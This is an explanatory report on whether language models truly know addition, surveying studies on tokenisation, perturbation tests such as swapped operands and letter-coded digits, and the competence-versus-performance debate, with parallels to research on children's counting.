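# Does a language model know simple arithmetic? Telling understanding from reliable calculation

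## What it means to know addition, and how a language model produces a sum

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing, and through this training it acquires abilities that nobody programmed in separately, including arithmetic. A model can explain how to add two numbers and help prove a new theorem, yet still give the wrong total for a long sum that a patient ten-year-old would get right on paper. Researchers disagree on what such an error shows about the model's knowledge of addition.

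Recent reports about OpenAI's models range from a proof in fundamental physics to a mistake in simple arithmetic. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that one of its unreleased models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, this is the first part of one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest open questions in mathematics. The proof has a version of about a million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Five outside physicists checked that the code matched the problem and accepted it on November 10. In August 2025, just after OpenAI released its GPT-5 models, VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5 rollout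 is not going smoothly* reported that GPT-5 had failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, where x is 0.79.

The two examples involve different models more than a year apart, and one wrong answer from one model in one setting proves little. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, one user gave the equation 50 times to each of four versions of GPT-5. The chat version got it right 4 times. The main version, on its lowest reasoning setting, got it right 47 times, and two smaller versions got it right every time. The same user found that typing the prompt on one line instead of three raised the chat version's success rate from roughly 10% to roughly 45%. Another participant found that it failed on 5.9 − 5.11 but solved 5.90 − 5.11. If that single forum remark holds up, the difficulty was more in lining up the decimals than in subtracting, much like the better-known confusion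 over whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

Sometimes it is unclear which model gave an answer. In September 2026 a widely shared video showed ChatGPT's voice mode insisting that "seventeen" contains three e's and identifying itself as GPT-6. An OpenAI employee then explained that voice mode was running an older model, according to Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), separates tasks on which a model plainly fails from tasks on which it seems adequate but turns out to be unstable. Telling the two apart takes many problems, repeated under known conditions, rather than a screenshot. *AI-rithmetic*, by Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), provides such records for addition and found that the accuracy of leading models falls as the numbers get longer.

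### Long addition

To add 147 and 255 by hand, we write one number under the other and add each column, starting from the right. In the ones column, 7 + 5 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1 to the tens column. A carry is the 1 that moves to the next column on the left whenever a column adds up to 10 or more. In the tens column, 4 + 5 plus the carry makes 10, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. In the hundreds column, 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the sum is 402.

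In long addition, you add the two digits in each column and the incoming carry, write the last digit of the total, and carry 1 if the total is 10 or more and 0 otherwise. If the digits are a and b and the incoming carry is c, the digit you write is (a + b + c) mod 10, the remainder after dividing the total by 10. The same steps work for two hundred columns as well as for three. In this report, "the addition rule" means any general procedure for adding two whole numbers of any length. Long addition is the familiar one, but a system could have the addition rule in some other form.

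In this example, the digits in the tens column add up to 9, one short of producing a carry. The 1 carried from the ones column raises the sum to 10, so the tens column produces a carry too. The leftmost digit of the answer is 4 instead of 3 because of the digits in the rightmost column.

### From tokens to a sum

Before a language model processes a sum, software cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. Developers differ in how they cut numbers. Among the models studied in *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 and OLMo 2 read 147 as one token, while Gemma 2 reads it as three separate digits. According to Bie and colleagues, GPT-5 cuts a long number into groups of three digits from the left and puts any remaining digits into a last, shorter token, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4. If the other number in the sum is 567, which is a single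 token, the token boundaries don't match the place-value columns, and the model has to work out from context which digits belong in the same column.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed series of layers, which combine information from different places in the text. It then outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses the scores to pick one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next. Each run of the network is called a forward pass. Since the pick is often partly random, the same question can get different answers.

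For a model with three-digit tokens, 402 can be a single token, so the model must work out all three columns and both carries in one forward pass. A model with single-digit tokens gets three passes, but it has to write the 4 first, and the 4 depends on carries that start in the ones column. Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, tested the effect of digit order by training NanoGPT, a very small language model, on sums of numbers with up to three digits. When the training examples gave the answer in the ordinary order, the model's accuracy stayed imperfect even with many more examples. When they gave the answer backwards, ones digit first, its accuracy jumped from poor to perfect at around 2,500 examples. The researchers' explanation is that in reverse order each new digit depends on only two digits and a carry, whereas the leading digit of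 a sum can depend on every digit of both numbers. The ordinary order is harder to learn, but models can still do well with it. Gemma 2, which works in single digits, got 98.5% of the simple additions right in the tests by Baeumel and colleagues.

How much a model must compute in a single pass depends on what it may do before it answers. In a direct answer, it writes only the total and uses no calculator. With written working, also called "chain of thought", it writes intermediate steps first. This splits a long sum into many short ones, and later passes can use the digits and carries already written. With a calculator or a code tool, the model only has to write the request and copy the result. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the older model GPT-3 in all three ways in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, and their tests included sums of up to 30 digits.

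When a model gets a correct total by using a tool, this mainly shows that it can delegate the calculation. Delegation can also fail. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, run code, it still got some sums wrong, either because it did not use the tool or because it miscopied the result. Written working is also hard to control in a test, because many recent models produce working that the user never sees. The forum test of GPT-5 probably mixed answers produced with and without such working. According to one participant, three of the four versions were "reasoning" models, which are built to work through a problem before answering, and the chat version was not.

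### Four things that "knows addition" can mean

Someone who asks whether a model knows addition may want to know whether it can state the rule, describing the columns and carries correctly. Or they may want to know whether the lists of numbers passing through the model's layers contain the right answer, which a researcher with suitable tools could read off regardless of what the model writes. A teacher would more likely want to know whether the model can apply the rule to numbers it has never encountered. An accountant would care about reliability, the share of attempts that come out right.

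Adding reliably, explaining the procedure and being able to apply it are separate abilities. A pocket calculator adds reliably but cannot explain how. Some pupils can recite the procedure but cannot carry it out past the first column. A tired bookkeeper applies the rule to each new page of figures and gets a few totals wrong, but no one concludes that the bookkeeper has forgotten how to add. Any claim that a system is reliable should also state the range of problems and conditions it covers, because a system that gets every two-digit sum right can still get most five-digit sums wrong.

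In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. For example, a boy who has learned chess by watching and normally makes legal moves knows how to play even if he cannot state a single rule, while a boy who can recite the rules but cannot make the moves does not. Ryle argued that skill could not consist in consulting rules, because consulting a rule can itself be done well or badly and so would require a further rule, and so on without end. He also distinguished skill from drill, and regarded giving the answers to multiplications by rote as a different ability from working them out. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson objected in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing-that, because it means knowing of some way that it is a way to do it. But they required a practical grasp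 of that fact, so neither they nor Ryle would accept a fluent description of long addition as proof that the speaker can add.

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of it on particular occasions, when limited memory, distraction and mistakes interfere. A speaker who gets lost halfway through a long sentence still knows the grammar. The distinction seems to fit arithmetic too. Most people cannot add two forty-digit numbers in their heads but can do it on paper, using the same rules. However, anyone can excuse any error as a failure of performance, so to justify the excuse they have to name the obstacle and show that the errors disappear without it, as the chat model's error reportedly did once both numbers had two decimals. With a language model, it is also not obvious what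 the ideal conditions are. Writing out the steps might help the model as paper helps a person, or it might bring in an ability the model doesn't use when it answers directly.

### GPT-3 in 2020

GPT-3's early addition results can easily support opposite conclusions about whether it knew how to add. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, an unusually large language model for its time, and tested it on 2,000 random problems of each type. After seeing some solved examples in the prompt, the model answered directly and scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit, 25.5% on four-digit and between 9% and 10% on five-digit. Although the rule for adding stayed the same, its score on four-digit sums was only 4% with no example and 14% with one.

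To check whether GPT-3 had memorised sums from its training text, Brown and colleagues searched that text for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in their test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus". They found 17. The model had answered about 1,600 correctly, so recall of those exact problems could explain few of its correct answers. They also noted that in its wrong answers the model often failed to carry a 1, which suggested to them that it was "actually attempting to perform the relevant computation rather than memorizing a table."

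The search makes a lookup table unlikely, though it would have missed the same sums in other layouts, such as columns of figures. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-3 had the addition rule, because a model could get many three-digit sums right without either a table or the rule. It could learn that adding numbers ending in 7 and 5 gives a total ending in 2, and combine such patterns with a good estimate of the total's size. The missed carries could come from a system that works through the columns and sometimes drops a 1, or from one that has learned to combine digits but has never properly learned carrying, the part of the rule that connects each column to the next.

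*Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) treats the same collapse at five digits as a sign that GPT-3 "did not effectively learn to perform arithmetic operations", since a system that had learned the rule should be able to apply it to numbers of any length. The researchers further trained GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, on numbers broken up into their digits, and concluded that this type of network can learn addition and subtraction, though multiplication is more demanding.

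The disagreement has since grown into three views. The first is that models learn many patterns that give correct sums on familiar kinds of problems, but no general rule. The second is that a capable model does have the addition rule but, like people, sometimes makes mistakes when applying it to particular numbers. The third is that explaining a procedure and carrying it out are separate abilities in a language model, so a perfect explanation of carrying is poor evidence that the model will carry correctly. Supporters of these views disagree about whether any record of answers could show which rule a system follows, and about whether the errors look like scattered slips or the result of a faulty procedure. They also disagree about whether to expect a general method or a collection of shortcuts inside the network. When the written answer is wrong, some expect to find that the network computed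 the right answer but failed to output it, while others expect that it never computed the right answer.

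## The view that models have learned patterns and not the rule

Someone who knows how to add can add two numbers that nobody has added before, whatever their digits or order. Some researchers therefore change a sum in ways that should not matter and check whether the model still answers correctly. They argue that a model that gets 4,812 + 377 right but 377 + 4,812 wrong is relying on patterns that fail when a sum looks different, rather than applying a general procedure.

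The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made an early version of this argument in *“Math is hard” — if you are an LLM* (2023), which discussed MathGLM, a language model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. MathGLM got 85.16% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5.43% for ChatGPT, but its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew. Marcus concluded that the model was "generalizing by similarity", doing well on problems close to its training examples and worse on those further away, and that it never learned the algorithm a calculator uses. He and the psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar argument in the early 1990s, when they suggested that children learn irregular past tenses by similarity but regular ones in a more abstract way that the neural networks of the time could not match.

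The model must have generalised somehow, because 50 million examples could cover less than 1% of the 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and Marcus did not claim that it had memorised the answers. His evidence that it generalised in the wrong way is the steady decline in accuracy as the numbers get longer. That evidence is open to question, because people who multiply on paper also make more mistakes with longer numbers. A better test would change the problem without requiring more calculation.

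### Three tests on 100,000 sums

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tried to build such tests for addition. They wrote 100,000 problems, each adding two whole numbers of up to 20 digits. The set contains every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, along with pairs of equal-length numbers from 3 to 20 digits and some additional large numbers. Each sum appears in both orders. The prompt told the model to think step by step before answering. Most models answered each problem ten times, but to save money the researchers ran some of the commercial and reasoning models only once, on a tenth of the problems.

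Yan and colleagues reasoned that if a system has learned the rule for addition, its accuracy may stay level or fall as the numbers get longer, but should never rise. It should also do equally well on A + B and B + A, and equally well when other symbols replace the digits. The 12 leading models in the study scored between 73.8% and 99.8% on ordinary digits, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the top. The researchers report that the models failed all three tests, and conclude that the models add by matching patterns. Nearly all these models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the three tests on models released in 2026.

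### Accuracy that rises with length

In the ordinary sums, many models did worse on numbers of 4 to 6 digits, recovered at 8 to 10 digits and then declined again. Yan and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that the models use different tricks for different lengths, since adding column by column leaves more chances for error in ten columns than in five. But they list accuracy at each length for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and it hardly fits the pattern of decline and recovery. Its accuracy falls from 99% on the shortest sums to 79% at 9 digits, stays there until 13, and then falls again. The only clear rise is from 51.5% at 19 digits to 57.7% at 20.

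Accuracy can also rise with length because of how a model splits numbers into tokens. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 does better when the number of digits is a multiple of three, so that the number divides evenly into three-digit tokens. Such a model could have learned the rule and still do better on nine digits than on eight. This may explain some of the rises and falls in accuracy of the Llama 3 models, which also use three-digit tokens, but it can't explain those of the Qwen models, which use one token per digit.

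### Swapping the two numbers

Long addition gives the same answer whichever number comes first, because swapping the two digits in a column changes neither the digit to write nor the carry. If a model keeps getting A + B right and B + A wrong, something other than long addition is affecting its answers.

Yan and colleagues checked 50,000 pairs and counted a failure when a model got one order right and the other wrong. At temperature 0, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token, three small models failed on an average of roughly 20% of pairs in at least 5 of 10 runs and 8.48% of pairs in all 10. In principle, ten runs at that setting are identical, so failing all ten shows little more than failing once. At temperature 0.7, the pick is partly random and each run is a new attempt. The same three models then failed all ten times on an average of only 52 pairs, or about 0.1%. The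 table gives the counts at temperature 0.7 for all seven models in this test, next to each model's accuracy on ordinary sums.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary sums | Pairs failing in at least 5 of 10 samples | Pairs failing in all 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33% | 1,678 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 3,232 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 3,961 | 151 |
| Llama 3 70B | 69% | 5,402 | 432 |
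| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 4,546 | 253 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 5,086 | 1,771 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 812 | 25 |

Some of these failures would occur even if order made no difference to the model. Suppose a model gets each sum right half the time, at random, whichever number comes first. On average, it will get one order right and the other wrong in half of the samples. It will do so in all ten samples for about one pair in 1,024, or 49 of the 50,000. Any other error rate would give fewer such pairs. The same model would also fail thousands of pairs in at least 5 of 10 samples, so the larger counts in the table are weak evidence that order matters.

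Chance could therefore explain the last column for Qwen2.5 72B and the two small Llama models, but not for the other four. Llama 3.3 70B is at 36 times the limit, so order does matter for that model on some pairs. The small Llama models have low counts because they get most sums wrong and their answers vary from one attempt to the next, so they rarely get either order right ten times running. Their low counts don't show that they understand addition better. There is a much better case that Qwen2.5 72B understands addition, since it is right 96% of the time and almost never depends on the order.

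### Letters in place of digits

The largest drop came when Yan and colleagues replaced the digits with letters. In their abstract, they report accuracy of at most 7.5% on these letter sums. That is roughly the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 99.81% of the ordinary sums right but only 7.51% of the letter sums. Several models in the full results scored higher, including GPT-4o (9.59%), DeepSeek-V3 (16.14%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (55.99%), which reasons at length before it answers. Many of the smaller models scored below 1%.

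In the published example prompt, the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for the digits 0 to 9, although the prompt never says so. The prompt gives the model a list of 55 small sums, such as v + i = r, along with instructions for adding in columns and two worked examples, one of which is dcce + dae = adaa (1996 + 126 = 2122). For each column, the model has to find the right entry in the list, and often a second one to add the carry, and there may be twenty columns. A person who adds well would also make mistakes. The test has an auxiliary demand, meaning that it requires something besides the ability it is supposed to measure.

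An easier version of the test gave very different results. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) told models which symbol stood for which digit, put spaces between the symbols, and used sums of three to five digits. When the symbols were meaningless strings of letters, GPT-4o got 94% right and DeepSeek-V3 got 100%, so unfamiliar symbols alone do not stop these models from adding. It is hard to say which of the several differences between the two studies mattered most, but length clearly matters. In two follow-up tests by Yan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B got 29% and 55% of the letter sums right when the numbers had up to three digits, and less than 1% when they had 18 to 20.

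De Leeuw and colleagues nevertheless side with the pattern view, because GPT-4o did badly when the symbols were replaced with words that formed a question. In one prompt, 34825 + 6071 became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word", with "France" standing for the plus sign. GPT-4o always tried to do the sum instead of answering the question, but it got only 40% of these sums right. The arithmetic and the dictionary format stayed the same, and only the meaning of the words changed. This is better evidence for the pattern view than the letter sums, because the change adds no extra steps. However, the experiment used only five different sums, with ten attempts at each, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 still got 94% right.

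Newer models also have trouble with numerals that people actually use. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai. The accuracy of four large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, dropped by about 66 to 87% on average. Yet the same models could usually translate the numerals into ordinary digits, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did correctly 92% of the time. Listing the matching digits in the prompt helped more than anything else the researchers tried, and they attributed many of the failures to reading the numerals rather than to arithmetic. A person with both skills would translate first and then add. The researchers did not test prompts that ask for written working, so the models may have had to translate and calculate at once.

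Base 7 is another change of notation, in which a column carries at 7 instead of 10. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave three-digit sums in base 7 to a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. It solved 8% of them at the first attempt, but 98% at least once in 32 attempts. These sums each have nearly 600 possible answers, so 32 random guesses would include the right one only about 5% of the time. The first-attempt score therefore badly understates what the model can do in this notation, though solving a problem once in 32 attempts is far from adding reliably.

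### Supplying the rule

If a model fails because it lacks the rule, supplying the rule might help. Yan and colleagues added a description of long addition and worked examples to the prompt, and several models did worse. They highlight Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 29.49 points. They also had another model, Phi-4, check the carrying in Qwen2.5-7B's written working, and the share marked correct fell from 74% to between 38% and 55%, depending on the version of the prompt. Llama 3 8B did much worse with one version and about the same with the other two. When the researchers instead asked models to explain addition before doing the sum, most did about as well as before or somewhat better, but Qwen1.5-7B's share of correct carrying fell from 47% to 8%.

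According to Yan and colleagues, the models could not apply the stated rule and relied on patterns instead. The results suggest that the models' usual way of adding differs from the method in the prompt. However, a model may have learned the addition rule in another form, and writing out every column gives it more chances to make a mistake. A person who adds well in their head may also stumble when following someone else's written procedure. The published comparison covers only six fairly small models, so it is weak evidence about the leading ones.

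Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task, gave the pattern view more support. Training Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary sums raised its accuracy on those from 83% to 97%, while its accuracy on letter sums fell from 0.58% to zero. When it was trained on letter sums instead, it got 31% of those right and none of the ordinary ones. If the model had a single rule for both notations, training in one should not eliminate its accuracy in the other. However, the model may have scored zero on ordinary sums because it no longer answered in digits.

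The model trained on letters got 97% of letter sums right for numbers of up to three digits, 23% for numbers of seven to nine digits, and none for numbers with more than twelve. It had learned to do short sums in the new notation without learning a procedure that worked for long ones. Models trained on general reasoning did better with letters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.57%, while a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 10.97%.

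### Models trained from scratch

Some of the best evidence for the pattern view comes from researchers who train their own small models, because they know exactly which sums were in the training data. Nobody outside the company knows this about a commercial model. Long addition needs only 200 facts, one for each pair of digits with and without an incoming carry (10 × 10 × 2). *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes a tiny model trained on every two-digit sum, which together cover all 200. It still failed on three-digit sums because it had not learned to combine those facts for a longer number. Such a model can also fail on familiar numbers in a new layout.

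*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a similar failure in GPT-2 small. (The title refers to the philosopher Saul Kripke, who asked how any number of correct answers could show which rule someone is following.) The researchers trained the model to add numbers of up to six digits. With sums written as plain text, it got 30% right at those lengths and none at longer ones. With a format that marked the columns, it got 99.5% right at the lengths it had trained on, 58% with one or two more digits, and 1.4% with three or four more. Anyone who saw only the 99.5% would conclude that the model could add. However, small models trained on a narrow range of sums may be a poor guide to much larger ones, and the researchers note that other formats let models add much longer numbers.

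### Sums too numerous to memorise

Something like a table of remembered sums can't easily explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 99.81% on ordinary digits. There are about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers alone, and no training text could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. Memory of particular problems also seems to matter less as models grow. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) tested seven Qwen2.5 models on every multiplication up to 99 × 99 and counted how often each problem appears in a large collection of web text. The correlation between that count and a correct answer was 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest. Part of the drop is expected, because the largest model got only 141 of 9,801 problems wrong, which leaves little variation for the count to correlate with.

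Sato also found that GPT-5.2, answering directly, gets every product right up to 126 × 126 but then gives 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. He thinks models gradually move from memory to an algorithm as they get larger. Marcus could reply that the 15,876 products in that range are few enough to memorise, and that an algorithm would not stop working at 127.

Defenders of the pattern view need a different explanation for long sums. The most promising is that models store small patterns and combine them. Song and colleagues repeat the claim that models match surface patterns instead of using an arithmetic algorithm, and cite research in which models struggle most with the middle digits. Bie and colleagues cite a study of the internal workings of Llama models that found a "bag of heuristics", meaning several flawed mechanisms that each push towards the right answer.

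This makes high accuracy on new sums much less surprising, but it makes the pattern view more like its rivals. Long addition itself combines 200 small facts and passes the carry along. If a model does this correctly for almost any pair of twenty-digit numbers, calling what it has learned "patterns" adds little unless the patterns fail somewhere that the rule would not. Researchers can find where the patterns fail in models trained from scratch, because they know where the training examples end. For the leading models, defenders of the view would have to say in advance where the failures should begin, and explain why random slips would not produce the same ones.

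## The view that models know the rule and slip in carrying it out

The second view is that a capable model has the addition rule and that most of its errors are slips, which tend to disappear when the model gets the same problem again. The argument rests on Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. A wrong total shows that a model lacks the rule only if other causes of the error have been ruled out.

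The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, made this argument about machines in general. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas one who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but when psychologists let them simply watch, they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a support. They seem to know that unsupported objects fall, and may drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

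Firestone thinks machines deserve the same care. Some image-recognition programs confidently label a meaningless black-and-white pattern "crossword puzzle", which people would never do unprompted. But the programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When researchers made people choose from such labels too, the people agreed with the programs more often than chance. Part of the difference between people and programs had come from how each was allowed to answer.

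### What can get in the way

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) applied the argument to language models in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They argue that researchers use the distinction in only one direction, asking whether a model that succeeds memorised the answer but rarely whether something interfered with a model that fails. They describe three kinds of interference: auxiliary demands, limits on how much the model can compute before answering, and competition between processes inside the network.

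A test of grammar illustrates auxiliary demands. A researcher can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better, or can skip the question and check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. The question also requires the model to understand an instruction and report a judgement, which is a separate skill from being sensitive to grammar.

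The example comes from *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024), which tested whether such demands hurt weaker models more, as they hurt younger children more. Hu and Frank tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For two reasoning tasks, they compared writing an answer with choosing one from a list. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model a question with reading its probabilities directly. The first method in each pair, the more demanding one, usually gave lower scores, and the gap tended to shrink as the models got larger. This trend was statistically significant in three of the four tasks, though one family of models, Pythia, mostly didn't show it. They also followed one model through its training, and its abilities showed up earlier with the less demanding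 methods.

Guessing could explain some of this. A model that picks at random from a list will sometimes be right, but one that writes random digits almost never will, so a weak model can show a large gap without any hidden ability. The grammar test is better evidence because both versions offer two options, so a guesser would score 50% on either.

In Hu and Frank's arithmetic example, larger numbers make a test more difficult, whereas turning the sums into word problems or pictures changes its auxiliary demands. By that standard, the auxiliary demand in the symbol test by Yan and colleagues comes from the unfamiliar letters, not the length of the sums. Tokenisation, the way software cuts up the numbers, could be another auxiliary demand. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), lists it among the things that can affect a model's performance,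 along with prompt format and restrictions on the output.

Unequal preparation can have a similar effect. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen (2023) noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. Comparing a model's direct answers with a ten-year-old's written sums has the same weakness, because the child has had years of lessons and is using paper. A fairer comparison would be with sums the child does in their head.

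Paper helps the child because it lets them do more work before answering. Millière and Rathkopf make the same point about models. Their clearest example is Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal computation before it produces a word. Researchers gave it a sentence about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, in which someone "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big." After a few repetitions Huginn preferred "jars", and after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". The model and the question were the same each time, so its first answer was poor evidence that it could not understand the sentence.

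Most models get the extra computation by writing out their working. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical results showing that the type of network behind these models cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single forward pass. But this limit may not explain a wrong direct answer to a sum. Although we work out carries one at a time on paper, they can be computed in parallel, as they are in many computer chips. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a particular model runs out of computation on a particular sum.

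Interference between processes is harder to observe from outside. In small networks trained on modular addition, the kind we do on a clock face, memorised answers kept spoiling the results for a while after the network had formed a general method. Similar interference might explain GPT-4o's trouble with the sums that De Leeuw and colleagues disguised as questions. The model may have known how to do the sums while the meaning of the words disrupted its calculation. We can't tell from the scores alone whether this explanation or the pattern view is right.

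### Adding by another method

Millière and Rathkopf also object to what they call "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it succeeds by a method that people don't use. Using addition as their example, they argue that a model that has learned a general way to add is competent at addition, even if its method looks strange to us.

This seems right, since people don't all add the same way either. Many would work out 298 + 47 by turning it into 300 + 45, and someone who uses an abacus never writes down a carry. It would be odd to say that these people can't add because they don't follow the steps of long addition.

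But the method has to be general. Millière and Rathkopf say that a giant table of memorised sums would not count, because it would be useless for any sum not in the table. The small GPT-2 model had not learned a general method for adding numbers in that format either. It added almost perfectly at the lengths it had trained on, but almost always failed with three or four more digits.

It is less clear how long a problem a method must handle for the model to count as knowing the rule. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which for a language model would presumably include enough space to write out its working. If a model with plenty of space still failed at a certain length, something else would have to explain the failure for it to count as a slip in carrying out the rule.

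### The scrambled alphabet

The best-known dispute over such an excuse is about analogies. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, and the task is to change *i j k l* in the same way. Most people answer *i j k m*.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar problems in its training text, so they reordered the alphabet and gave the model the new order in the prompt. GPT-3 did much worse than people. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version of the test with 28 scrambled alphabets and several made of other symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy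 fell sharply as the alphabets became less familiar. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the normal one, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the scrambled-alphabet problems require a model to count to find each letter's position in the new order, and that language models are bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it did about as well as people. It typically used code to find the letters' positions, although nobody had told it to.

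Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded. In one of the scrambled alphabets, *b f z t* changes to *b f z n* because *n* comes straight after *t*. Seeing this requires knowing which letter follows *t*, but not that *t* is the ninth letter. The models could usually find the next letter. When Lewis and Mitchell asked for it directly, GPT-4 was right every time, and it was right 97% of the time about the previous letter in cases where the scrambling had moved one or both letters. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and colleagues, pointing out that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take along the alphabet, but can easily do so by looking back at it.

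The experiment with code suggests that something other than poor analogical reasoning limited GPT-4, but it doesn't show that the obstacle was counting, because Webb and colleagues changed more than one thing. They told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it worked without code, but left it free to reason at length when it used code, which it usually did. The written working may therefore have helped as much as using code to count. A version with written working but no code would have separated the two effects.

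Counting also can't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They gave people and models grids of numbers with one number missing. GPT-4 got 81% right when the gap was always in the bottom right corner, but only 48% when it could be anywhere. People did slightly better when the gap could move. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions of a simple grid, so it had apparently understood the layout. Replacing the digits with other symbols made almost no difference to people or models. If moving the gap created an obstacle unrelated to analogies, that obstacle still needs to be identified. The models tested are much weaker than current ones, and Lewis and Mitchell did not test any of them with written working.

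### Children who miscount

Decades earlier, psychologists had a similar argument about whether three-year-olds, who often miscount, understand counting. In *The Child's Understanding of Number* (1978), Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel argued that young children already follow the principles of counting, even when they get the wrong number. Three of these principles are that each object gets exactly one number word, the words always come in the same order, and the last word gives the number of objects. Some two-year-olds count with their own list, such as "two, six, ten", but use the words in the same order every time, so they seem to understand that the order must stay fixed.

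Gelman and Elizabeth Meck (1983) tested whether children understood the principles without making them count. In *Preschoolers' Counting*, they asked children to watch a puppet count and say whether it had counted correctly. The puppet sometimes skipped an object or counted it twice, mixed up the order of the number words, or gave the wrong total. The children were good at catching these errors, even with more objects than they could reliably count themselves. When they had to do the counting, they made more mistakes with larger groups and had the most difficulty when a transparent cover stopped them from touching the objects. Gelman and Meck concluded that the children implicitly understood the principles and miscounted because of the demands of the task.

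James Greeno, Mary Riley and Gelman (1984) later divided competence into three parts in *Conceptual Competence and Children's Counting*. Conceptual competence is an implicit understanding of the principles. Procedural competence is the ability to plan actions that satisfy them, such as moving each object aside after counting it. Utilisation competence is the ability to see how the situation bears on the plan, for example that objects in a row are easy to keep track of. For a language model doing a sum, the equivalents would be understanding why ten ones make a ten, putting the steps in a workable order, and recognising which digits belong in the same column. GPT-5's chat version reportedly had trouble lining up decimals, which would be a failure of utilisation competence.

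Other psychologists thought children learn the procedure first and the principles later. Diane Briars and Robert Siegler (1984) had children judge a puppet that sometimes made real counting errors and sometimes counted in an unusual but correct way, such as starting in the middle of a row and coming back for the rest. A child who understood the principles should reject only the errors. Younger children often failed to tell the two apart, even though many of them could count normally. Briars and Siegler concluded that the children had learned a routine before learning which parts of it mattered.

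Karen Wynn (1990) found more evidence for this in *Children's Understanding of Counting*. She asked two- and three-year-olds to hand over a certain number of toys. Many who could count a row of objects grabbed a handful when she asked for a number like five. They didn't seem to realise that counting would tell them when they had five.

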